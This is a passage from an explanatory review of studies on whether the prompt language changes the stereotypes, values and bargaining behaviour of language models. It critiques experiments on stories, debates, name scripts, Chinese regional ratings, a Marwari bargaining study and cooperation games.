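The prompt language also changed where the characters came from. Among characters whose origin was clear, 84% were South Asian in the Hindi stories and 80% were Latin American in the Portuguese ones. In the English stories, 37% were Latin American and 33% North American. Setting a Hindi story in India is ordinary cultural adaptation, but it limits which stereotypes can appear. Only 2% of characters in the Hindi stories came from Latin America, so a model had few chances to portray Latin American immigrants as uneducated. Some of the difference in stereotypes between languages therefore comes from who is in the stories, and the model's associations with each group may have stayed the same.

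### Majorities and minorities

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether the prompt language affects which groups a model harmfully stereotypes. Before running the tests, they listed the majority's region of origin and religion for each language, along with several minorities. They predicted that models prompted in a given language would produce fewer harmful associations about its majority, and more about the minorities, than in other languages.

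For each model, researchers counted the harmful associations about a group in one language and subtracted the average count in the comparison languages. For Latin Americans in English, the median difference was +2.56, and only one of the 23 models had a negative difference. Harmful associations were also more common for sub-Saharan Africans and Jews in French, for people from the Middle East in Dutch, and for South-East Asians in Chinese than in the comparison languages. They were less common for Hindus and South Asians in Hindi.

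Le Jeune and colleagues' results are mixed. Of the 40 tests with enough data, 11 came out significantly as predicted, 11 came out significantly the other way and 18 found no significant difference. The researchers write, however, that the significant results support their predictions with two exceptions. Muslims were listed as a minority for eight languages, and harmful associations about them did not increase significantly in any of the eight.

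Ten of the 11 reversals concerned Christians. Models produced more harmful associations about Christians in all seven languages with a Christian majority, and fewer in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. These ten results amount to one finding, because the tests compare the same two sets of languages. The associations also had little to do with religion, linking Christians with traits such as little education, illiteracy and African origin.

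Le Jeune and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the word "Christian" evokes different people in different languages. In the English stories, 78% of Christian characters had a low income, 46% were Latin American and 48% were immigrants. The harmful associations may therefore be about poor Latin American immigrants, who happen to be Christian in these stories. This explanation fits the figures, but it needs a separate test because the researchers proposed it after the prediction had failed.

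If they are right, the stereotype attached to a community label can change with the prompt language. A model might associate "Marwari" with a rich business family when prompted in English and with a neighbour when prompted in Rajasthani. The story experiment could not have detected this because its origin categories are as broad as "Southern Asia" and it has no categories for castes or for communities within a country.

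### Smaller languages and British raters

All ten languages are the main language of at least one country, and most have very large amounts of text. The results therefore don't show what happens in a regional language such as Marwari or Low German. They also can't simply be extended to smaller languages, because the number of harmful associations had no clear relationship with the amount of web text in a language.

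The raters may also have missed stereotypes that are well known in India or Ukraine, because all of them lived in the United Kingdom and about 90% were White. Le Jeune and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their counts of harmful associations as minimums, especially in languages other than English.

The models also rated the harm of the same associations, and their average ratings broadly agreed with the human ones. But they underestimated the harm of stereotypes about education, income, religion, immigration and living in the countryside, and overestimated the harm of gender stereotypes. The stereotypes in the German dialect study, such as "rural" and "uneducated", are among those that models underestimate, so a developer who uses one model to check another for bias could easily miss them.

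Le Jeune and colleagues also tried adding an instruction against bias to 3,555 prompts. One version asked the model to write "with a focus on fairness and objectivity", though they describe it as encouraging diverse characters. This version had no measurable effect. The other told the model not to "propagate or rely on stereotypes" and worked somewhat better.

| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
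|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The fall from 393 to 327 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall from 94 to 81 plausibly could be, given the number of comparisons. Even if the smaller fall is real, most of the harmful associations remained.

### Choosing who plays the bigot

In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) asked for stereotypes almost openly, whereas the story prompts never mentioned them. The researchers told a model to write a debate between a "modern-region expert" and a "stereotyped-region expert", and to choose the two experts' groups from a list: Westerners, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans. In a debate on women's rights, the stereotyped expert might defend restrictions on how women dress. They used 1,200 prompts in each of seven languages and ran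 them three times on four models from 2024, with the list in random order. A model choosing at random would give each group the stereotyped role 20% of the time.

The table shows how often each model gave that role to Arabs and to Indians in the debates on women's rights.

| Model | Arabs, English | Arabs, Hindi | Indians, English | Indians, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 80.1% | 7.0% | 18.9% |
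| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94.3% | 78.6% | 5.7% | 21.4% |
| LLaMA-3 | 85.5% | 29.4% | 13.3% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek | 99.5% | 87.8% | 0.5% | 12.2% |

All four models chose Indians more often in Hindi than in English, but only LLaMA-3 chose them more often than Arabs in Hindi. LLaMA-3 made a similar switch in debates on religion, where it chose Indians 4.9% of the time in English and 62.1% of the time in Hindi.

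Hindi also made Indians more likely to get the favourable role, so these figures may not show that it activates a stereotype about Indians. In GPT-4o's debates on terrorism, Indians were the modern side 5.3% of the time in English and 36.8% in Hindi, and they were almost never the stereotyped side in either language. Hindi may make the model more likely to choose Indians for any role, with the role depending on the topic. An agent that speaks Marwari might likewise mention Marwaris more often without bargaining any differently.

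Saeed and colleagues also conclude that bias gets worse in low-resource languages (those with little text), but their evidence is uneven. In debates about "backwardness", GPT-4o gave Africans the stereotyped role 58.4% of the time in English. That figure rose to 77.3% in Nigerian Pidgin but fell to 42.3% in Swahili, although both are low-resource languages. DeepSeek gave Africans the role more often in both languages than in English. Because someone must play the stereotyped expert in every debate, the format can show only how a model shares out that role, not whether it stereotypes more in one language than in another.

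The prompts used the word "stereotyped", so a model could fill the role by naming the group that people commonly stereotype in this way. Saeed and colleagues reply that the models also wrote detailed, harmful arguments for the groups they chose, but the prompt required the models to write the debate. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with neutral labels such as "Expert A" and "Expert B", which would show whether models make the same choices without the hint.

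### Names and scripts

Translating a prompt from English into Hindi or Thai changes the writing system as well as the language. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, separated the two. They gave 45,000 full names from nine ethnic groups to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and asked the models to predict each person's score in a mathematics competition and rate the person's authenticity. The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai, and the Chinese and Thai prompts gave the names in either the Latin alphabet or the script of the prompt.

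The researchers then ranked the nine groups by their scores in each version and compared the rankings using a *rank correlation*. The correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

GPT-4o-mini's mathematics rankings hardly depended on the language of the prompt, but they did depend on the script of the names. When the names were in the Latin alphabet, the average correlation between the English, Chinese and Thai versions was 0.94. The average correlation fell to 0.66 between versions with Latin names and versions with names in Chinese or Thai script. With a Thai prompt, Chinese names ranked first when written in the Latin alphabet and sixth when written in Thai script. DeepSeek's mathematics rankings barely changed, with every correlation at 0.90 or above.

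Authenticity ratings were less stable. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last in English, but first when both the prompt and the names were in Thai script. DeepSeek also ranked them first in that version, but only fifth when the prompt was in Thai and the names were in the Latin alphabet.

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that a script may itself signal cultural context. Alternatively, the models may recognise some names poorly in an unfamiliar script. A Russian or Hispanic surname spelled in Thai letters must be rare in training text, and a model that fails to identify a name's origin cannot apply the usual stereotype to it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, script could affect a comparison of English with Marwari, which is normally written in Devanagari. Hindi uses the same script, so comparing Marwari with Hindi would avoid this problem.

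### When the prompt names the group

The strongest evidence that stereotypes stay the same across languages comes from China. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six recent models to rate the residents of all 34 of China's provinces and other top-level regions on eight traits, from 1 to 5. Four traits, such as friendliness, measured warmth, and the other four, such as intelligence and ambition, measured competence. The researchers collected the ratings first in Chinese and then in English.

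Every model ranked the regions similarly in both languages. The rank correlation between languages was at least 0.75 for both warmth and competence, and above 0.90 for competence in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2 gave lower ratings overall in English, by 0.74 points for competence, but kept the regions in much the same order.

Models can therefore have different stereotypes about groups within one country. The Marwari explanation depends on such differences, but the German dialect study did not find them. Some of these differences may come from a general stereotype about rich and poor places. Richer regions got higher ratings for competence and slightly lower ratings for warmth. The average rank correlation between competence and the size of the regional economy was 0.81.

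Di and colleagues also made the models choose between two people who were identical except for their region, for example for a job or a research place. In 20 of 54 combinations of model and task, one region won all its comparisons and another lost all of them. Even a slight preference is enough to produce this result when a model has no other basis for choosing. The researchers ran these tests only in Chinese, so the results do not show whether the models' decisions, as opposed to their ratings, would stay the same in another language.

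The stability of the Chinese ratings may be compatible with the changes in the stories and debates. For the ratings, the model assessed a group named in the prompt, while for the stories and debates it had to choose at least some of the people or their attributes itself. The prompt language may affect which people a model writes about more than what it associates with a named group. This is at most a rough pattern, because the authenticity ratings are an exception.

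Like the German results on naming a dialect, the pattern suggests that the name "Marwari" could affect the haggling agents whatever language they speak. But there is a huge amount of text about Chinese provinces in both Chinese and English, while a model's training data may contain much less about a small community in one language than in another. Nobody has run the same comparison for speakers of a regional language.

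### Values and factual answers

A model may also express different values or give different facts in another language, but neither is a stereotype in itself. For example, a model can advise a user in Chinese to put their own family first because Chinese texts often give that advice. The advice expresses a value and need not involve a generalisation about Chinese people, such as the belief that they put their families first.

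Lu, Song and Zhang gave GPT psychological tests in Chinese and English for *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). Its answers in Chinese were more "interdependent", emphasising relationships over the individual, and more "holistic", giving more weight to context. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Lu works, ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same differences, which reflect values common in China and the United States.

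In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) object that the study used only two models and 4 to 12 questions per task. They wrote 30 to 60 new questions for each of four experiments and tested eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Overall, the prompt language made almost no difference. GPT's answers differed significantly between languages in two experiments and ERNIE's in one, while those of Claude, Gemini and Grok did not differ significantly in any.

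This is a good reason to doubt that all models take on a Chinese outlook when prompted in Chinese, but it does not show that Lu and colleagues were wrong about the models they tested. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang could not repeat the original tests exactly. Sun and Wang also made the models give a reason for each answer, which may have changed the answers. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, which left less room for the language itself to affect the answers.

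Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, found that models gave mostly similar answers to ordinary questions about values across languages. Piper asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 15 questions in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, three times each. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that a son's education matters more than a daughter's. They also told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. Many people around the world would answer the education question differently. If a language made a model answer like a stereotypical speaker, the answers should have varied more.

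In one exception, DeepSeek supported a user's plan to join a protest when asked in English but tried to talk the user out of it in Chinese. Models also refused borderline questions more often in English and French than in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese. A researcher who counts only the answers could mistake this difference in refusals for a difference in opinions.

Piper warns against using culture to explain what is often random variation in a model's answers. In one example, ChatGPT was asked which qualities children should learn. In Chinese, it began with good manners and included hard work, while in English it began with tolerance and respect. DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance and respect in Chinese, which counts against attributing ChatGPT's answers to a difference between Chinese and Western values.

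Piper also noticed that Claude reasoned in English before answering in the user's language, which could explain why the answers were so similar. An agent that plans its offers in English and then translates them into Marwari might also be unaffected by the language. But developers have probably trained their models far more on questions about equality and violence than on haggling, so a model that expresses the same values in every language may still bargain differently in some of them.

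Models' answers about political facts seem to depend more on the prompt language. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers got more Beijing-friendly answers from GPT-4o and Claude Opus in Chinese than in English, and that a study in *Nature* found evidence of Chinese state media in training data. If models repeat claims about China from Chinese texts, that could explain the difference without any stereotype about Chinese speakers. Likewise, an agent that haggles harder in Marwari could be imitating the haggling in Marwari texts without associating Marwaris with trade.

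## A bargaining experiment in Indian languages

Sinha and colleagues posted the first version of *The Language of Bargaining* on 7 January 2026. It compared English with Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati and Marwari. The revised version omits Marwari and has three times as many runs and proper statistical tests, but it has no hypothesis about stereotypes.

### Three games

Both versions use NegotiationArena, a platform where language models bargain with each other. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built it for *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* At every turn, a model fills in a template with its resources, goal, reasoning, answer to the last offer, message and new proposal. The program hides the reasoning from the opponent.

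In the *buy-sell game*, player 1 sells an object that cost 40 ZUP (an invented currency) to make, and player 2 is willing to pay up to 60. Neither knows the other's figure. Suppose the seller opens at 56, the buyer offers 46, the seller comes down to 52 and the buyer accepts. The *seller advantage* is the price minus the seller's cost, here 12. The *buyer advantage* is the most the buyer would pay minus the price, here 8. The two always add to 20. The seller wins if the price is above 50, and the buyer wins if it is below 50. The *win rate* excludes ties. Agents can make deals at a loss, so a seller who accepts 35 has an advantage of −5.

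In the *ultimatum game*, player 1 proposes how to split 100 units of money with player 2. Player 2 can reply with a counteroffer, unlike in the textbook version, where player 2 can only accept or refuse the first proposal. Either player can accept the other's proposal, and if they never agree, both get nothing. Sinha and colleagues recorded the *initial offer* to player 2, the final *payoffs*, and the *acceptance rate*, which they define as the proportion of proposals that player 2 accepts. In all three games, they also counted the *rounds* of conversation before the final decision.

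In the *resource exchange game*, player 1 starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and player 2 has the reverse. Each player's goal is to end up with as many units as possible. The *trade volume* is the number of units that change hands. If player 1 swaps 10 X for 10 Y, the trade volume is 20, but both players still have 30 units. The score counts X and Y equally and the total is always 60, so a player can gain only what the other loses, although Sinha and colleagues call the game cooperative.

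### One added line

The players were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all from 2024 or earlier and long out of date by late 2026. Every model played every other model in both roles, for a total of twelve pairings. For the Indian languages, the English system prompt included an instruction for both agents to speak and bargain only in the given language and to "negotiate accordingly". Sinha and colleagues also told the models to give only a short rationale for each move, so that long reasoning would not mask the language's influence.

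The English games had no such line. A closer control would have been "You speak and bargain only in English. Negotiate accordingly." Without that control, a difference between English and the Indian languages could come from either the language or the extra instruction. One line can change the results of these games a lot. When Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4, as player 2 in the ultimatum game, to be cunning and insult its opponent, it won 82% of the games that were not ties. Without that instruction, it almost never got more than half the money.

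The word "accordingly" is also ambiguous. It may mean only that the agent should keep to the language, or that it should bargain as speakers of that language do. A model that read it the second way and played a hard-nosed trader would be following a stereotype, but this would not count as stereotype activation, because the prompt had roughly asked for it.

Results from these four models may not carry over to others, even in English, because an average over four models depends heavily on which ones are chosen. In Bianchi and colleagues' buy-sell games, most pairs of models settled below 50, so buyers usually did better. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) replayed the three games in English with newer models and found that each model had its own pattern. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a weak buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to come out ahead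 in both roles. When Gemini played against itself with the same limits of 40 and 60, the seller did better.

### The trader result

In the first version, Sinha and colleagues predicted that Marwari would activate the stereotype of the trader. The results of the buy-sell game seemed to support this prediction. The average seller advantage was 12.32 in Marwari and 6.89 in English, which means average prices of about 52 and 47. Sellers won 60.47% of the decided games in Marwari and 41.98% in English.

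Both agents had received the same line, but the seller names the first price, and opening prices influence final ones. Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between opening and final prices in GPT-4's games, and Ríos and colleagues found about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If "Marwari" made both agents equally tough, the seller might still benefit from being tough first. Comparing the sellers' opening prices in Marwari and English would test this, but the published buy-sell results cover final prices, not opening ones.

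The results of the resource exchange game did not support the idea. Player 1 also speaks first in that game, which consists entirely of trading, yet Marwari did not help player 1. One could reasonably reply that a shrewd trader wants a good price and this game has no prices, but that narrows the original claim after the result is known.

Chance is another possible explanation, because Sinha and colleagues ran each pairing only ten times per language and did no significance tests. Twelve pairings make at most 120 games of each kind per language. The errors they reported give a rough idea of how many ultimatum games they actually counted. For a rate p measured over n games, the standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Rearranged, this gives

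n = p(1 − p) ÷ (standard error)²

For example, an acceptance rate of 90% with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points would imply 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.029², or about 107 games. For the ultimatum results in the first version, this method gives an estimate of 100 to 115 games per language. The paper does not report this range.

A similar estimate suggests that the Marwari gap was not just noise. In the revised version, the seller advantage in English had a standard deviation of about 12. If the spread was similar in the first version, and each language had about 110 games, chance would typically move the difference between two averages by 12 × √(2 ÷ 110), or 1.6. The gap between Marwari and English was 5.43, more than three times as large. The win rates are consistent with 52 wins in 86 decided games in Marwari and 34 in 81 in English, and chance would produce a difference that large only about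 2% of the time. Sinha and colleagues had also singled out Marwari in advance, so this comparison was not picked afterwards as the most striking of many. Something about the Marwari games probably favoured sellers, at least with these models and this prompt.

### Does similarity to Hindi leave only the stereotype?

Sinha and colleagues argued that agents bargain differently in Marwari because of the stereotype about Marwaris. They reasoned that Marwari is too similar to Hindi for linguistic differences to explain the behavior, so the remaining explanation is what people associate with Marwaris.

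The languages are less alike than this requires. On a standard list of 210 basic words, Marwari shares only about 50% to 65% of its vocabulary with Hindi. Many of its pronouns and question words are different, and its word for "not" is *koni*, while Hindi's is *nahin*. A model can also know one language better than another even when the two are very similar. Hindi is an official language with an enormous press, while Marwari has no official status in India and schools do not teach in it. A model that bargains well in Hindi may therefore misread a Marwari counteroffer.

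The agents may also have written something close to Hindi when told to write Marwari. The first version didn't check which language the conversations were in. If they were in Hindi, the argument is stronger in one respect, because the sentences would be about the same in both conditions and only the name of the language in the English instruction would differ. But the result would then be about the effect of the word "Marwari", and would be weak evidence about the effect of speaking the language.

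That word names a community as well as a language, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that they used "culturally associated labels". Such a label can evoke wealth, caste, migration or Rajasthan as well as shrewdness. *RupeeBias (2026)*, an audit of the economic guidance that models give to Indians, separates region from merchant caste by having one user say "I am Gujarati" and another "I belong to the Baniya community". The bargaining prompt did not make this kind of distinction.

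The other Indian languages are the best test of the argument because they show how much prices move when nobody has predicted a trader stereotype. In the first version, the seller advantage in Punjabi was 11.14 ZUP. That is 4.25 more than in English, or nearly four fifths of the gap between Marwari and English. If switching to Punjabi, or the added line, could raise prices that much, the trader stereotype is needed to explain only the remaining 1.18 ZUP in Marwari. With about 110 games per language, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

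The Gujarati results also count against the stereotype explanation. Gujaratis have a reputation for commerce too, and the Baniya merchant caste comes from both Gujarat and Rajasthan, so if a trader stereotype raised prices, it should do so in Gujarati. But in the revised version, Gujarati had the smallest seller advantage of the three Indian languages, 7.93, and sellers won only 31.60% of decided games, compared with 41.23% in English. A model might associate trading more strongly with Marwaris than with Gujaratis, but nobody measured either association in these models.

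### Fewer blunders

An average price can also rise because agents make fewer mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues found that in 20% of its buy-sell games, GPT-3.5 mistakenly aimed to sell for exactly 40, its cost, instead of for as much as it could get. Those games were in English, so this mistake can happen even without an unfamiliar language.

GPT-3.5 did worse still in the revised experiment by Sinha and colleagues, although they seem to mix up the two roles in their text. They report that in English GPT-3.5 had a seller advantage of 0.2 to 0.9 and a buyer advantage of 26.5 to 28.1, and that GPT-4o had a seller advantage of 19.1 to 20.0. These ranges conflict for the games in which GPT-4o sold to GPT-3.5, because the two advantages in a deal must add up to 20. They would make sense if 26.5 to 28.1 is what other models gained when buying from GPT-3.5. On that reading, GPT-3.5 typically accepted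 32 to 34 for an object that had cost it 40.

In Gujarati, the worst seller's average loss shrank to between 0.4 and 2.0 ZUP, while the advantage of GPT-4o, the best seller, fell from nearly 20 to between 13.3 and 16.5. If the language line had made the models shrewder, it should have helped both, or at least not hurt GPT-4o. It looks more like the line disrupted whatever each model usually does.

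Sinha and colleagues report in the first version that GPT-3.5's losses as a seller shrank in Marwari as well. GPT-3.5 was the seller in a quarter of the games, so if an average loss of 7 ZUP disappeared entirely, the overall seller advantage would rise by 1.75 ZUP, about a third of the gap between Marwari and English. This can't be the whole explanation, because sellers in Marwari also won far more often, and avoiding a sale at 33 doesn't bring the price above 50. But part of what looked like shrewd trading may have been a weak model making smaller losses.

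### What changed in the revision

The revised experiment has 30 runs of each combination of 12 pairings, 4 languages and 3 games, or 4,320 runs in total. The table compares it with the first version.

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Indian languages | Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati, Marwari | Hindi, Punjabi, Gujarati |
| Runs per pairing | 10 | 30 |
| Significance tests | None | Yes, with correction |
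| Seller advantage, English | 6.89 | 7.12 |
| Seller advantage, Punjabi | 11.14 | 8.17 |
| Seller advantage, Marwari | 12.32 | Not included |
| Seller win rate, English | 41.98% | 41.23% |
| Seller win rate, Marwari | 60.47% | Not included |
| Punjabi opening offer in the ultimatum game | Highest of all languages | Lowest of all languages |

Sinha and colleagues don't explain why they left out Marwari and the stereotype hypothesis, either in the revised paper or in the abstracts they presented at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR. Without a stated reason, the omission isn't evidence that the Marwari result failed to repeat, but it does leave the first version as the only source of data on that result.

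In the buy-sell games, Punjabi's lead over English fell from 4.25 ZUP to 1.05 after the revision, and the revised tests could not distinguish it from zero. With more than 300 games in each language, the revised data fit a true difference of anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.8 ZUP, a range that excludes the original 4.25. The original Punjabi lead would also have passed the rough check that the Marwari gap passed, because it was more than two and a half times the typical chance variation, but it still shrank by three quarters.

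The English buy-sell results hardly changed between versions, which makes the comparison with Punjabi fairly trustworthy. In the ultimatum game, however, the average opening offer in English roughly doubled, to 43.31. The English games had no language line in either version, so language cannot have caused the increase. Something else about the experiment or the way it measured offers must have changed, so the ultimatum figures from the two versions may not be comparable.

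The sharpest reversal was in the Punjabi agents' opening offers, which went from the most generous to the least generous, with an average of 37.96. Anyone looking for a stereotype of Punjabis could have found one to fit either result. The reversal may come from the larger sample, the unexplained change in the experiment, or both.

### Tests and checks

The revised paper compares all four languages with each other, which takes six tests for every measure. With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. Sinha and colleagues therefore used the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one. The correction ranks the six p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by 6 and divides it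 by its rank. For the acceptance rate in the ultimatum game, the comparison of Punjabi with English had the second-smallest p-value, 0.0045, so its corrected value is 0.0045 × 6 ÷ 2, or 0.0135, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. Hindi had the third-smallest, 0.0292, and its corrected value of 0.058 is slightly above the limit.

The researchers also ran a program that identifies Indian languages on every turn of the conversations. Depending on the game and language, between 89.65% and 97.85% of turns were in the language the prompt had asked for. The agents therefore mostly followed the instruction, but this doesn't show that they understood the language well, since the program would also recognise clumsy Punjabi as Punjabi. GPT-4o gave its rationale in the language of the game, while the other models often switched to English for theirs, so some agents may have planned in English even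 when they bargained in a language such as Gujarati.

There should be 360 buy-sell games per language, but the results cover 350 in English, 325 in Gujarati, 319 in Hindi and 308 in Punjabi. Bianchi and colleagues found that some games on their platform broke because models used the wrong format. If the missing games broke for this reason, the failures were concentrated in the Indian languages. In the included games, agents reached a deal 99.4% of the time in Punjabi and 97.1% in English. Counting every missing game as one without a deal would reverse the order, to 85% for Punjabi and 94% for English.

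### Three effects that remained

Some effects in the revised data did pass the corrected tests. In the ultimatum game, player 2 accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 84.4% in Gujarati and 86.7% in Punjabi. Bargaining also took longer in all the Indian languages, averaging about 3.1 rounds, compared with 2.55 in English. In the resource exchange game, agents traded 16.05 units in English and between 18.59 and 18.77 in the Indian languages.

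The lower acceptance rates may overstate how many more negotiations broke down. If a game without acceptance paid nothing, the two players' average payoffs could add up to at most 93.1 in English and 84.4 in Gujarati, but they add up to 98.3 and 93.9. Perhaps player 1 accepted a counteroffer in some games, which the acceptance rate does not count, or the scoring may have left the 100 units with player 1 after some failed negotiations. If the explanation is counteroffers, then much of the difference between languages is in which player accepted, and relatively few additional deals failed.

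The increase in trade is the most uniform result. Agents traded about 2.6 more units in each of Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati than in English, and the three languages did not differ significantly from one another. Stereotypes about three communities with different reputations would be unlikely to produce the same shift. A common cause fits better, and the added line is an obvious candidate, since all three Indian conditions had it and English did not. The extra trade did not raise average payoffs, which stayed close to 30 in every language. Sinha and colleagues describe the increase as "richer exploration", but the agents could equally have been swapping more units to no purpose.

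They also conclude that Indian languages make bargaining less stable when players compete over a fixed amount. That conclusion holds only for the ultimatum game. In the buy-sell game, which is also competitive, the recorded agreement rates were slightly higher in the Indian languages. Language had a significant effect only on the length of that game, which averaged 3.42 rounds in Punjabi and 3.09 in English.

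### Putting the instruction in the language itself

Sinha and colleagues then repeated the ultimatum game with three other versions of the language line. Two were English paraphrases, and the third was in the target language and its own script, so an agent told to speak Punjabi read that instruction in Punjabi. The table shows how often player 2 accepted.

| Version of the line | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
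|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| First rewording | 93.3% | 78.3% | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| Second rewording | 93.3% | 73.3% | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| In the target language | 91.9% | 75.3% | 83.7% | 68.9% |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English with every version, so this finding does not depend on one English sentence or on the Latin alphabet. It is the most robust result in either version of the study, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The first rewording was supposed to mean the same as the original line, yet it lowered acceptance in Punjabi by almost 17 percentage points, more than the original 6.4-point difference between Punjabi and English.

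The other ultimatum results held up less well. With the first rewording, negotiation length did not differ significantly between languages. With the line in the target language, the original effect reversed, and negotiations in all three Indian languages were significantly shorter than in English. Punjabi still had the lowest opening offers, but the gap from English shrank from 5.4 units to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

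Sinha and colleagues conclude from these variants that the language of the conversation caused the effects, not the script or phrasing of the instruction. It is fair to rule out script for acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi, but the large changes between rewordings show that phrasing also matters. The conclusion doesn't hold for the length of bargaining.

The variants also don't settle what role the community label plays. An instruction to speak only Punjabi has to name Punjabi in any script, and the agents still read the game's rules in English. The researchers tried the translated instruction only in the ultimatum game and never in Marwari. Translating it into Marwari would not have helped much anyway, because the same word means both the language and the people in Marwari, as it does in English.

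## Cooperation games and group simulations across languages

Besides bargaining, agents may have to decide whether to trust a partner, pay into a shared fund or object when a group mistreats someone. If English prompts evoke a national stereotype of individualists and Vietnamese prompts one of people who put the community first, agents should cooperate more in Vietnamese. Three recent studies can be used to check such predictions. They cover only national languages, such as Vietnamese, Arabic and Japanese, so they can't show how an agent would behave in Marwari or Bavarian. But models are trained on far more text in the national languages, so poor comprehension is less likely to hide the effect of a stereotype.

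### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma on FAIRGAME, a platform that Alessio Buscemi and colleagues presented in 2025. FAIRGAME gives each agent the rules and game history in the language under test. The prompt also gives each agent a cooperative or selfish personality.

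In each round, an agent chooses either "Option A" (defect) or "Option B" (cooperate). The table shows the agent's prison sentence in years, so lower numbers are better.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 10 |
| Agent defects | 0 | 6 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets 2 or 4 fewer years by defecting, but if both defect, each gets 6 years instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish a defection in the next round. But the agents know that the game lasts ten rounds, so nobody can punish a defection in round ten. If both will defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine gains them nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfectly rational, selfish players would therefore defect throughout, but language models often cooperate.

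Researchers describe an agent's play by comparing its moves with four simple rules. The first two are *always cooperate* and *always defect*. Under *tit for tat*, the agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Under *win-stay, lose-shift*, it also cooperates first, then repeats its own last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected.

| Last round | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
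|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | Defect |
| Only the agent defected | Cooperate | Defect |
| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate |

Ten rounds of mutual cooperation are consistent with both of these rules and with "always cooperate", so nobody can tell from such a game which rule the agent followed. In many other games, no rule fits the moves exactly, so a small neural network trained on artificial games picks the closest one.

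These labels are weak evidence about the two conditional rules. In *More at Stake*, a larger follow-up by Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), 95% of the cases labelled "tit for tat" and 97% of those labelled "win-stay, lose-shift" did not exactly fit any rule. A tit-for-tat player should also respond only to its partner, but in all six models the agents' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. There is therefore little evidence for claims such as that Chinese prompts favour tit for tat. The cooperation rate is a more reliable measure because it requires no classification.

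### Vietnamese as generous and as selfish

The 2025 paper gives two incompatible accounts of how prompt language affected play in the prisoner's dilemma. According to an appendix, English prompts produced the most agents that always defected, and Vietnamese prompts produced the most that always cooperated. Huynh and colleagues attribute the English result to individualistic ideas in the training text and the Vietnamese result to "collectivist or community-oriented norms associated with the language". According to the main text, however, Arabic prompts produced the most constant defectors and Vietnamese prompts the second most, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that culture explains this pattern too.

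At least one Vietnamese result looks more like a misunderstanding. When the researchers cut all penalties to a tenth of their normal size, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to aim for more years in prison instead of fewer. Someone who saw only its moves might have called it uncooperative.

The same paper includes a *public goods game*, in which members of a group decide whether to pay into a shared pool. Three agents each contribute 10 units or keep them. The program multiplies the pool by a factor r and divides it equally, whoever contributed:

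payoff = r × (total contributions) ÷ 3 − own contribution

Suppose r is 2. If all three agents contribute, the pool of 30 becomes 60, each agent receives 20, and each gains 10. If one agent keeps its money, the pool of 20 becomes 40 and each agent receives 13.3. The two contributors gain 3.3 each, while the free rider gains 13.3. An agent therefore earns more by free riding than by contributing, but if all three free ride, none of them gains anything.

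Free riding is more tempting when r is low. An agent that contributes 10 gets 10 × r ÷ 3 back, so it loses 6.3 when r is 1.1 but only 0.3 when r is 2.9. The researchers tried 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, and agents contributed more when r was higher, as expected.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. In both English and Vietnamese, about 40% to 60% of agents contributed at the start, and contributions fell over the ten rounds, faster and further in Vietnamese. Among agents with the cooperative personality, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. Agents with the selfish personality hardly ever contributed in either language.

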